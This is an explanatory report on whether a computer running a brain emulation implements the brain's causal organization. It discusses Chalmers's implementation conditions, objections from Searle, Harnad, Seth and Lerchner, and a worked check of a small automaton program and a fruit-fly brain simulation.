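# Whether a computer that emulates a brain has the brain's causal organization

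## What is being asked when a computer runs a brain as a program?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer, where it should behave much as the original would have.

Even if the emulation behaves correctly, one can still ask whether the computer has the brain's causal organization. A brain is tens of billions of cells acting on one another at the same time. An ordinary computer has a processor that fetches numbers from memory, alters them and puts them back, and the numbers representing two neighbouring neurons never act on each other directly. The computer may have the brain's pattern of cause and effect in a different material, or it may only hold a very good description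 of that pattern, like a wiring diagram, along with a mechanism for keeping the description up to date.

The difference matters because the philosopher David Chalmers defends the view, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), that a mind depends on a system's pattern of cause and effect and not on what the system is made of. Stating this view properly requires some definitions, starting with what it means for a physical system to run an abstract machine.

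### Automata, and what it takes to implement one

The simplest abstract machine for the purpose is the finite-state automaton (FSA). It has a finite set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a table of rules. Each rule has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes to state S′ and produces output O′. A coin-operated turnstile, for example, has two states (locked and unlocked) and two inputs (a coin and a push), so its table has four rules. These rules don't specify what the turnstile is made of.

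An automaton is a mathematical object and does nothing until a physical system runs it, which philosophers call implementing it. On Chalmers's account, a physical system P implements an automaton M when there is a suitable mapping f, a function that says which physical states count as which formal states, and likewise for inputs and outputs. The mapping is suitable if, for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) in the table, whenever P is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter some state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and give an output o′ with f(o′) = O′. Many physical states can count as one formal state. For example, a locked turnstile is in the formal state "locked" whether it is warm or cold.

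The state of an FSA is a label with no parts, so it describes a brain poorly. Chalmers therefore uses the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of component values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take finitely many values and has its own rule, which determines its next value from the whole current list and the input. The variables in a running program form such a list, and so do the rounded activity levels of a set of neurons.

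Take a CSA with two components, x and y, and one input, u, each of them 0 or 1. Its rules are

x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

where the prime marks the next value, and XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree. Both components change together, each working from the old values. The output is the value of x at the start of the step. With two components and one input there are eight transitions.

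| x | y | u | x′ | y′ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This two-component CSA stands in for a brain automaton, meaning a CSA with the same parts, states and pattern of interaction as a given brain at some chosen level of detail. A brain automaton would have billions of components and a table too large to print. Nobody thinks the small CSA is conscious, but many of the puzzles about running a brain automaton on a computer already arise with it.

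To implement a CSA, a physical system has to come apart in the right way as well as change in the right way. There must be a division of its internal state into components [s¹, …, sⁿ], and a mapping f from the values of each physical component to the values of the matching formal component, with similar divisions and mappings for inputs and outputs. Then, for every rule

([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ])

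a system whose state and input map to the left-hand side must reliably go, because of that state and input, into a state and an output that map to the right-hand side.

"Every rule" includes rules that a particular run never uses. If the two-component automaton starts at (0, 0) and u is held at 0, it stays at (0, 0) forever and uses only the top row of the table. A block of wood with two zeros painted on it would match that history, but it does not implement the automaton, because there is no way to set its x to 1 and find y at 1 a moment later. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, states the requirement as a conditional: if the system were in a given state, however it got there, it would make the right transition. This requirement is a large part of the reply to several philosophers who have argued that a rock or a wall implements any program. It is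 also demanding, since Chalmers counts at least 10^1000 such conditionals for a CSA with a thousand components of ten values each.

The system must also really have the parts that the CSA describes. Relabeling the four states of the example as A, B, C and D gives an ordinary FSA, which a dial with four positions could implement if something turned it. The dial does not implement the CSA, because it has no separate parts for x and y. Chalmers excludes such cases by requiring each component to correspond to its own physical region, but concedes that this may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it, and it would be odd to say that such a computer implements nothing. Chalmers sketches two repairs, a looser test of independence or a two-stage definition, and leaves the matter open.

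One physical system can implement several automata at once. The computer on Chalmers's desk was running a text editor and a clock program, along with many simpler automata contained in those. So we can't speak of *the* computation a system performs, but whether it implements a particular automaton is still a matter of fact.

### The pattern without the material

Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links between them work. On this account, causal topology consists only of what a CSA description specifies: the parts, the states each can be in, and how each depends on the others. Anything that implements a brain's CSA therefore shares the brain's causal topology at the level of detail the CSA describes. Chalmers wants that level to be fine enough to determine behaviour, and guesses that for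 a brain this means neurons or something coarser. Neurons have continuously varying quantities and a CSA has discrete values, but Chalmers thinks this matters little, because background noise in the brain would swamp differences in the tenth decimal place.

An organizational invariant is a property of a system that survives any change that preserves the system's causal topology. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is not flying. A digestive system rebuilt in metal, with every causal pattern intact, extracts no energy from food. The two-component automaton does have organizational invariants.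 For example, if it starts at (0, 1) with u held at 0, it alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever, and so does anything that implements it, whether in silicon or in plumbing.

Chalmers claims that most mental properties, unlike flying, depend only on a system's causal topology. There are exceptions, such as knowledge, which depends partly on the world outside the head. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) applies the claim to conscious experience as the principle of organizational invariance: if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. "Functional organization" here means causal topology with inputs and outputs included. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time; otherwise a sleeping twin would count as sharing the experiences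 of the twin who is awake. Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic, and supports it with thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace neurons. Not everyone finds these convincing. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) tries to show how someone could reject the best known of them.

According to the principle, having the brain's fine-grained organization is enough for a system to share the brain's mental properties. Nothing follows about systems without that organization. An octopus lacks the organization of a human brain, but the principle gives no reason to doubt that octopuses feel things. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who receives silicon implants and slowly becomes paralysed. Chalmers replies that silicon which fails to duplicate the original organization is irrelevant, because the principle then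 "does not even come into play". Mogensen adds that the principle could be true even if only neurons and their supporting cells could ever have that organization.

If a computer running a brain automaton has the brain's organization, anyone who accepts the principle has to accept that the computer also has the brain's experiences. If the computer lacks that organization, the principle does not settle whether it is conscious, and a case for or against would need a different basis.

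### Host, guest and emulation

The physical machine that runs an emulation is the host, and the automaton it runs is the guest. Both words come from computing, where engineers have long made one computer run a software version of another, called a virtual machine. A limited number of computers already ran virtual machines in 1974, when Popek and Goldberg wrote *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures*. In a wider sense, a virtual machine is any automaton that exists because hardware or another automaton is running it. A brain automaton on a computer would be one. So is the two-component example when a laptop stores x and y in separate memory cells, and its processor computes the new values and writes them back. The host has its own parts and rules, which are nothing like the guest's.

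"Emulation" is also a computing term. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from simulation, which mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the system's internal causal processes, at some suitable level of description. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) adopts their distinction and illustrates it with a diary, which contains far less information than its writer's brain. A model built from the diary will most likely give a made-up answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would find the memory trace, or report that there is none.

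Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version in a footnote. The original's state z changes by a rule d, so that z(t+1) = d(I, z(t)), where I is the input, and the model's state changes by a rule D. The model *simulates* the original if it gives the same outputs, to within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the original if, in addition, D is the same rule as d, up to a one-to-one recoding of states.

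That last clause lets through more than one might expect. Recode the two-component automaton by putting p = x and q = x XOR y. The rules become

p′ = p XOR q

q′ = q XOR u

with p as the output. Each state of the new automaton corresponds to exactly one state of the old, all eight transitions match, and the outputs agree. By the footnote's test it is an emulation. But in the original neither component depends on its own previous value, and in the recoded version both do. A machine whose only parts are p and q has a different causal topology from the original and does not implement the original CSA, even though the two are the same FSA. So the word "emulation" does not settle whether a computer has the brain's organization. Sandberg and Bostrom also give a looser definition, a one-to-one model in which all the relevant properties of the system exist. That would rule out the recoded machine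 if the division into parts counts as relevant, and they themselves call the choice of relevant properties a crucial issue.

### Two questions that come apart

One question is whether the computer implements the brain automaton. It does if its physical states can be mapped to the automaton's states so that each part makes the right transitions, including from states the run never visits. This question is about circuits, programs and the definition of implementation. The other question is whether implementing that automaton is enough for a mind. That depends on what minds depend on, and inspecting circuits can't answer it.

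One can consistently say that a system has a brain's organization and deny that it is conscious. Searle does this for at least some hosts. He allows that a sequence of water pipes might realize the organization of a brain, but denies that the pipes would be conscious. Somebody who thinks that consciousness is a biological process, and needs living neurons as water needs hydrogen and oxygen, can say the same about a computer. That person would want something closer to a physical duplicate, which also shares the brain's material make-up. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) are much more open to conscious machines than Searle, but they also hold that implementation alone does not settle whether a system is conscious. They want the states in the mapping to be real divisions in the system's own workings, not groupings picked out by an observer.

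Someone might also think that a computer lacks the brain's causal organization and still suspect that it is conscious, because they think some other feature of it is enough. So when someone objects that a computer running a brain program is "only simulating" a brain, they may mean that the machine lacks the organization, or they may accept that it has the organization but think that a mind needs something else.

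## Is a simulated brain like a simulated storm?

In 1980, Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating a fire or a storm. He argued that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The objection would stand even if the simulation were perfect. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), grants that a computer can simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or the pattern of flights over Latin America. He rejects the common reply that the brain is an exception because brains process information and storms do not. When you see a car coming towards you, particular electrochemical reactions produce a particular visual experience, an event as concrete as a hurricane or the digestion of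 a meal. A vision program takes in an array of numbers and outputs a sentence about a car, and the sentence is information only for somebody outside the machine who reads it.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the same case with a furnace. A simulated furnace can heat a simulated house but not a real one. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Harnad accepts that a computer running a simulation has causal structure of its own, since it is a physical object with things going on inside it. But when the computer simulates the solar system, he argues, that structure belongs to hardware executing an algorithm. Nothing in the machine orbits anything, and the hardware obeys different differential equations from the planets. The program corresponds to the planets only formally, as the equation x² + y² = r² corresponds to a circle without being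 round. We can systematically interpret the program's symbols as standing for the planets.

According to Harnad, some people think that minds are different because cognition is invisible to everyone but the cognizer. Other people can observe the behaviour a brain produces and, with instruments, its internal activity, such as firing and secretion, but only the person whose brain it is can observe the thinking and feeling. We can see that a simulated heart pumps no blood, whereas a simulated brain that felt nothing would still say all the right things. This is a good account of how people could overlook a missing mind, but it gives no reason to think that the mind is missing.

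### Replicated or only simulated

Chalmers first replies by distinguishing a program from a machine running it. Searle had argued that running a program can't be enough for a mind, because minds have meaningful states, programs are purely syntactic (they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape), and syntax isn't enough for meaning. Chalmers answers that only the program is syntactic. The running computer is a physical process in which circuits and voltages causally affect one another, much as neurons do.

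Chalmers answers Harnad's remaining complaint, that these are the wrong causes and effects, by using organizational invariance as a test. If the machine has the target's causal topology, it replicates every property that depends on causal topology alone and only simulates the rest. A laptop running the two-component automaton really goes through the automaton's states, but it doesn't have the weight of a version built from brass levers. Being a hurricane fails the test, as flying and digestion do, because a hurricane needs wind and air. So Chalmers agrees with Searle and Harnad about all their examples except the mind.

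The case is fairly easy for a large class of mental properties. Chalmers calls learning, belief and perception *psychological* properties. Following the philosophers David Lewis and David Armstrong, he holds that a state is a belief because of the part it plays in a larger causal system. A machine with the same causal topology as a brain has states that play the same parts. Anyone who accepts this definition of belief should therefore accept that the machine has beliefs too, leaving aside the contribution of the outside world.

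Feelings are harder, because Chalmers does not think that a causal role defines them. He relies instead on a thought experiment about "dancing qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Suppose that a neural system and a silicon system could have the same causal topology but different experiences. Chips could then replace neurons a few at a time, turning the first system into the second without changing the pattern of interaction. Two systems along the way must differ in experience even though they differ in less than a tenth of their parts. Now suppose the more neural of the two is given a copy of the other's silicon circuit, alongside the neurons it would replace, and a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the experience, say from red to blue. But the person can't notice, because noticing would change the brain's later processing, and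 by hypothesis the processing follows the same pattern on both settings. Chalmers finds it absurd that experiences could dance back and forth unnoticed, and concludes that experience is an organizational invariant.

Harnad objects that Chalmers's premise already assumes the conclusion. If feeling is a physical property like motion or heat, the switch could turn it off, and the system would still say "I am feeling", now falsely, because the thought experiment stipulates that its behaviour stays the same. Harnad argues only that the thought experiment can't rule out such unfeeling doubles, not that they are possible. On the view that the commentary calls "dynamism", feeling may need *some* physical dynamics beyond the running of a program, though synthetic parts might supply them instead of neurons.

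Harnad is right that the scenario contains no contradiction. But Chalmers is proposing a law of nature, so his argument only has to make the alternative hard to believe. How hard it is depends on whether one can accept that a person's whole inner life could vanish at the flick of a switch without changing any of their thoughts (in the functional sense), memories or remarks. Harnad's position awkwardly implies that our sincere reports of feeling would be the same if we felt nothing. He more or less accepts this, and argues that feeling seems causally superfluous in *any* explanation of what we do, computational or otherwise. Someone who can't accept it has a reason to side with Chalmers, but that reason doesn't prove him right.

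### What survives without the assumptions

The full reply to the storm comparison assumes that the host really implements the brain automaton and that mental properties are organizational invariants. Even without those assumptions, some simulations of X are themselves X. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a simulated calculator is a real calculator, since silicon, gears and carbon can all calculate. A participant in *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether an emulated Atari console lets you play the game *Adventure*, and it does. So anyone who argues from the word "simulation" to the absence of a mind must first show that minds are more like storms than like calculators. The calculator example doesn't show that minds are like calculators, either, because the choice of example rests on what *From cacophony to hierarchy* identifies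 as a hidden premise about which level of description consciousness depends on.

If the host implements the brain automaton, it has every property of the brain that depends only on causal topology. On Chalmers's account of psychological properties, these include a good deal of memory, learning and reasoning, but the host might still feel nothing. The further claim that minds are organizational invariants does not by itself establish that any particular computer has the brain's organization, since the computer might be only a display driven by a recording.

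Harnad seems willing to grant that a computer can implement a physical system's causal structure. Harnad imagines a computational heart, physically running, that mirrors the causal structure of a real heart "isomorphically" and still pumps nothing. In calling the machine's causal structure the wrong one, Harnad compares two complete physical systems, with all their forces and materials. Chalmers compares only the pattern of interaction among certain parts. A computer can share that pattern with a brain and differ from it in nearly every other physical respect. The two are therefore closer on the first assumption than the furnace example suggests, though they disagree about the second.

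### Four ways for a machine to match its target

"Simulation" can mean several things. Kanai and Ma define four relations between a machine and its target, and these apply to a storm and a brain as follows.

| Relation | What it requires | Storm | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer reads the machine's states as representing the target's | Numbers that a forecaster reads as pressure, temperature and velocity | Numbers that a researcher reads as membrane potentials, synaptic weights and spikes |
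| Implementation | Some correspondence between the machine's states and an automaton's preserves the transitions, including under other inputs and perturbations | Changing one stored pressure changes later values elsewhere as the storm automaton's rules dictate | Changing one stored potential changes later values elsewhere as the brain automaton's rules dictate |
| Intrinsic realization | The machine implements the automaton, and the states in the correspondence are real, causally effective divisions in the machine | The stored pressures are distinctions that the machine's own workings depend on, and there is still no wind | The stored potentials are distinctions that the machine's own workings depend on |
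| Duplication | The machine also has the target's physical make-up | Moving air and water, in other words a second storm | Living tissue, in other words a second brain |

A computer would have to duplicate a storm to produce real wind. Kanai and Ma think that if consciousness is computational at all, intrinsically realizing the brain's causal organization is enough to produce it. They think people who dismiss simulated brains often mistake a failure to duplicate the brain for a failure to realize its organization. They respond similarly to the remark that simulated water isn't wet. The computer stays dry, but inside the simulated world the water may play water's causal roles, such as making a virtual body float or dissolving virtual salt. Whether it counts as real water depends on which causal relations one is asking about.

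A system that implements an automaton by Chalmers's definition already meets much of the stricter requirement for intrinsic realization. Kanai and Ma illustrate the gap between the two with an observer who finds a clever code under which a system's rich internal states follow an automaton's transitions for all the relevant inputs. If someone then disturbs the system, the coded states may stop behaving like the automaton's. A system that fails in this way doesn't implement the automaton by Chalmers's definition, which also covers states the system never visits.

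Kanai and Ma then prove a conditional result. If a conscious property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organization, and a machine intrinsically realizes a brain's organization, then the machine has that property too. The proof takes a few lines, and they acknowledge that the conclusion follows directly from the premise, which already makes the property an invariant of that organization. No real machine will match a brain exactly, so they add an approximate version. If a difference of size d in organization can change experience by at most L × d, for some fixed number L, then a machine whose organization is within ε of the brain's has experiences within Lε of the brain's. They don't give a value for L, and they leave open how to measure the distance between two experiences. If tiny physical differences could make large differences to experience, they say, the measure of organization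 would have to include those physical details.

Given the theorem, a critic can either say that the machine fails to realize the brain's organization, and point to what is missing, or deny that consciousness depends on organization.

### Biological naturalism

Biological naturalists deny the second assumption. They hold that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on what living things are, not only on how their parts interact. Searle, the best-known older defender of this view, insists that in a brain "the specificity of the neurophysiology matters desperately".

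The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the fullest recent statement of the view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Kanai and Ma list the relevant biological features as neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells), metabolism, membranes, neurotransmitters, and the way an organism maintains itself. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, Seth is still open to conscious AI of an unfamiliar kind that is "in some relevant sense alive".

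Several commentaries attack the link between these features and life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks that a balanced science of AI consciousness can't do without the view, but notes that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and the surprising abilities of very minimal systems, make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. *Steam-engine naturalism* finds it problematic to use Seth's theoretical sources to restrict consciousness to biological systems. These sources include predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors, and the free energy principle, a related and much more general account of how living things keep themselves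 going.

Whether a simulated brain is like a simulated storm depends on why biological features are thought to matter to consciousness. For example, a cell maintains itself by continually rebuilding the membrane that keeps it in existence. This might matter as a pattern, in which parts keep producing the parts that produce them. If so, a brain automaton made only of neurons and spikes is too coarse, and the remedy is a finer one with components for metabolism and membrane repair. This is compatible with organizational invariance. Alternatively, it might matter that the cell is really taking in energy and making membrane. A computer that simulates every lipid still makes no membrane. Only on this view do the biological facts count against the second assumption and make a simulated brain like a simulated storm.

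Kanai and Ma accept that a digital emulation fails if such features are constitutive of consciousness, but ask biological naturalists to say what the features contribute, since calling them biological explains nothing by itself. This seems fair, but it applies to both sides. Chalmers can't identify a mechanism by which organization produces feeling, and relies on thought experiments about replacing neurons. Biological naturalists can cite the fact that every system we are confident is conscious is alive. But every such system also has a brain-like organization, or something close to it, so we can't tell from the known cases which of the two matters.

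### Does computation need somebody to interpret it?

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument that would make the preceding discussion unnecessary. It argues that AI can simulate consciousness but never instantiate it, and that we can know this without a finished theory of consciousness. Lerchner allows that a non-biological machine could be conscious because of its physical constitution, though never because of the program it runs, so the view is not a version of biological naturalism. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but does not speak for the company, as PPC Land reported in *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

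Lerchner starts from the usual account of implementation, in which a mapping f takes physical states to abstract ones. Lerchner says the abstract states are concepts, such as "red" or "pain", which exist only in beings who have had experiences and abstracted what those experiences have in common. The mapping must therefore exist in the mind of such a being, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker. The mapmaker sorts continuous voltages into a finite alphabet of symbols. Without a mapmaker, the voltages don't compute anything, so computation requires an experiencing subject to exist already and can't produce one.

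The step about concepts fails, at least as an argument against Chalmers. The formal states of an automaton are places in a table of transitions, not concepts, and Chalmers deliberately keeps meaning out of the definition. A Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with randomly chosen rules may have no sensible interpretation, but an engineer could still build one and check that it works. The mapping f is a mathematical function, and a system implements an automaton if there is a function under which the required conditionals hold. Somebody has to think of the function to state this fact, but the fact holds whether or not anybody does, just as Oslo was north of Rome before anybody invented latitude.

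Lerchner comes close to granting what Chalmers needs. He distinguishes *discretization*, in which a physical system settles into stable states (such as a transistor holding at five volts), from *alphabetization*, in which someone assigns those states to symbols. Discretization is a physical fact that doesn't depend on anyone assigning symbols. Chalmers's definition requires only stable states that reliably cause one another in the right pattern.

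Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as stock prices. All three readings are possible, but a device that only steps through a series has hardly any structure to disagree about. Chalmers had already set aside automata without inputs as unsuitable for describing minds, largely for this reason.

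The two-component automaton is a better test. Suppose that an observer swaps the labels 0 and 1 everywhere, so that X = 1 − x, Y = 1 − y and U = 1 − u. The rules become X′ = Y, and Y′ = 1 when X and U agree and 0 when they differ. These rules define a different automaton, but the same device implements both. So Lerchner is right that nothing in the voltages makes one of them a 1. But each transition under the old labels corresponds to exactly one under the new. There are still two components, the first still copies the second, and the second still depends on the first and the input, so the observer's choice of labels did not change the causal topology.

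Lerchner also argues that what a symbol means has no causal effect, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires when its membrane voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would answer that the physical dynamics *constitute* the experience in a living brain but not in a computer. That may be true, but it is a claim about what experience depends on, and the argument was supposed to work without such a claim.

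In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop (2026) is sympathetic to Lerchner's conclusion and traces the argument back to Searle, among others. Searle's version, from a 1990 lecture, is the more careful one. It is remembered for the claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the right form. Searle admits that a tighter definition of computation, one that requires causal relations among the program's states, would probably exclude the wall. But he maintains that calling anything a computation would still be an observer's interpretation, just as a natural object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one.

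But Searle also allows that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same form as a text editor running on a computer. That is enough for the argument about minds, because Chalmers's principle concerns the pattern. If Searle would rather not call the pattern a computation until somebody uses it, Chalmers can state his principle without that word.

A better, related objection concerns which groupings of physical states should count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) tries to make implementation precise with a formal theory of when a coarse causal model correctly summarizes a finer one, and finds that the theory raises pointed questions about which mappings are admissible. Kanai and Ma answer with a list of conditions. Among other things, interventions must change the grouped states in a lawful way, and a system's present group, together with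 the input and any intervention, must determine the next group. Bishop replies that physical facts alone never fix the choice of states or the system's boundary. Perhaps they don't fix a single choice, but a machine can meet the conditions under several groupings at once. If one of them yields the brain automaton, the machine still implements that automaton, even though other groupings also meet the conditions.

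## Does an ordinary computer meet the conditions for implementing the automaton it runs?

Chalmers's conditions for implementation concern particular transitions, so a simple computer running a small automaton can be checked against them one transition at a time. Chalmers doesn't work through a case like this, and the check below is this report's own.

The guest is the two-component automaton with the rules x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u. The host has one processor, which carries out one instruction at a time. Its memory has a cell for each of x, y and u, and also contains the program, as in nearly every ordinary computer. A register called the program counter contains the number of the next instruction.

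### One program that fails and one that works

The obvious program has two instructions:

x := y

y := x XOR u

The sign := means that the value of the right-hand side is stored in the cell on the left. Suppose the guest is in state (1, 0) and u is 0. The first instruction copies 0 from y into x. The second computes 0 XOR 0 and stores the result, 0, in y. The cells end up at (0, 0), but the guest's rules require (0, 1). The guest's components change together, whereas the processor overwrites the old x before using it to compute the new y.

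This program does run an automaton correctly, but not the intended one. Its rules are x′ = y and y′ = y XOR u, so x affects only the output. The programmer's intentions don't change which automaton the program runs.

A scratch cell, t, cures the fault by keeping the old x until the processor needs it. With input and output included, the program is:

1. send x to the output
2. t := x
3. x := y
4. y := t XOR u
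5. read the next input into u and go back to 1

The table follows both programs through all eight transitions.

| x | y | u | (x, y) after instruction 3 | (x, y) at the end | (x, y) at the end without t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
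| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With the scratch cell, all eight results match the guest's rules, and the first instruction sends the right output each time. The four middle rows are wrong without that cell.

### Which moments count

After instruction 3, x and y are equal whatever state the guest is in. If u stays at 0 and the guest starts at (0, 1), the guest should alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the cells go from (0, 1) to (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and back to (0, 1). Someone who read the cells after every instruction would say that the machine breaks the rules, because a guest in (1, 1) with u at 0 should stay there.

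So the mapping has to treat the cells as a guest state only at step boundaries, when the program counter is at 1. Accounts of implementation need to allow this even for simple devices, since a turnstile passes through half-turned positions that are neither locked nor unlocked. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* allows a physical state to correspond to no formal state, and requires only that the next different formal state the system reaches is the right one. Chalmers's definition requires a state to cause the right successor reliably, but does not specify how soon.

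We have to limit which moments we choose, because if we could pick them after watching a run, we could find almost any sequence in it. Here the program counter determines the moments by the same physical condition on every step, whatever the values of x and y. Other limits on mappings matter more when one virtual machine runs on another.

### Interfering with the cells

We can test transitions that a run never uses by changing a cell from outside. If we start at (0, 0) with u at 0 and set y to 1 at a step boundary, the guest's rules give (1, 0) as the next state, and the host reaches it. If we instead set y to 1 just after instruction 3, the processor has already copied the old y into x, and instruction 4 overwrites y before anything else reads it. The host then ends the step at (0, 0), as it would have without the change. The y cell therefore influences the guest's next state for only part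 of each cycle.

Wyrd Smythe, in the blog post *Algorithmic Causality*, doubts that stored states are part of a computer's causal topology at all, and calls them at best a scratch pad that the system uses while working out the next state. This is a fair description of t. But changing y at a step boundary changes the next x, exactly as the guest's rule requires, so y is more than a record of what the machine has done. (One might still object that y acts on x only through the processor, which is a separate dispute.)

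Smythe also asks how exact a computation has to be, and whether the program may sometimes repeat a state, skip every fiftieth one or insert a random one. On Mallah's account, pausing in a state is harmless, but skipping one generally isn't, because the machine then makes a transition that the rules forbid. A random state ends one run of the automaton, and another may begin from there. Chalmers's word "reliably" presumably allows for the occasional errors that real machines make, though he doesn't say how many.

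Some interventions on the host have no counterpart in the guest. If the host starts again at (0, 0) with u at 0, and someone sets t to 1 just after instruction 2, the next state is (0, 1), but the processor has already sent 0 to the output. No transition of the guest with u at 0 combines that state with that output. Other examples are changing XOR to AND in the stored program, which would make the machine run a different automaton, and moving the program counter so that the processor skips half a step.

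The cells x, y, u and t have 16 possible combinations of values and the program counter has five positions, so the host has 80 states, even if we ignore the contents of the stored program. The counter is at 1 in 16 of these states. Two of them correspond to each of the guest's eight combinations of state and input, because the old value of t makes no difference. The other 64 states correspond to nothing in the guest.

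### One organization among several

In the paper that sets out the conditions, Chalmers writes that a system implements a computation when "the causal structure" of the system mirrors the computation's formal structure. The 80 states show why that can't be quite right. In *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), a reply to commentators, Chalmers corrects the phrase to "a causal structure". He also suggests adding a clause so that the transitions need to hold only while certain background conditions are in place.

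In the example, the background conditions are that the power stays on, the program stays in memory and nobody interferes in the middle of a step. Brains have background conditions too, such as a supply of oxygen. The clause would be too permissive if the conditions could vary from one transition to the next, since they could then include whatever outside help each transition needed. The computer needs only one set of conditions for all eight transitions.

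Given those conditions, the host implements the guest. Separate cells correspond to the guest's separate components, and every transition is right, including those that a particular run never uses. But the host as a whole doesn't match the guest part for part and state for state, because it also has the organization of a processor fetching and executing instructions, which the guest lacks. A critic who says that the whole machine's causal structure is not the guest's is therefore correct, but the definition doesn't require the whole machine to match. Whether a mind could depend on one of the several organizations a machine has is a separate question.

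### A fly's brain on a computer

The same reasoning applies to much larger guests. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of an adult fruit fly's brain, based on a wiring diagram that other researchers had reconstructed from electron microscope images. The model has 127,400 neurons, and the diagram contains about 50 million synapses, the junctions at which one neuron acts on another.

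For each neuron the computer stores two main numbers. One is v, the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the other is g, which represents input from other neurons that is still taking effect. They change according to

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52 mV)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Without input, v drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts and g fades to zero. If v rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. Its v then returns to the resting value, its g goes to zero, and it can't respond for the next 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach other neurons, where each synapse raises g by 0.275 millivolts if the firing neuron is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the neuron is inhibitory.

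A digital computer has to work through these equations in steps. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the model with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. On each step, the computer multiplies each variable's rate of change by 0.1 milliseconds and adds the result to that variable's stored value. For example, if a neuron is at rest with a g of 10 millivolts, one step raises v by 0.05 millivolts and lowers g to 9.8 millivolts.

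The order of updates could cause the same trouble within a neuron as in the two-component example, because the new v has to be computed from the old g. The order in which neurons are updated doesn't matter, because a spike takes 18 steps to arrive, so no neuron's new values depend on what another neuron did in the same step. Spikes wait in a buffer until they are due. Wang and colleagues used the delay when they divided the network among eight processes on a conventional computer, so that the processes needed to exchange spikes only once every ten steps.

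Unlike t, this buffer has a counterpart in the guest. The model's next state depends on spikes that neurons sent up to 18 steps earlier, so a CSA for the model has to include the spikes in transit among its components. In the living fly, these components correspond to signals traveling from one cell to another.

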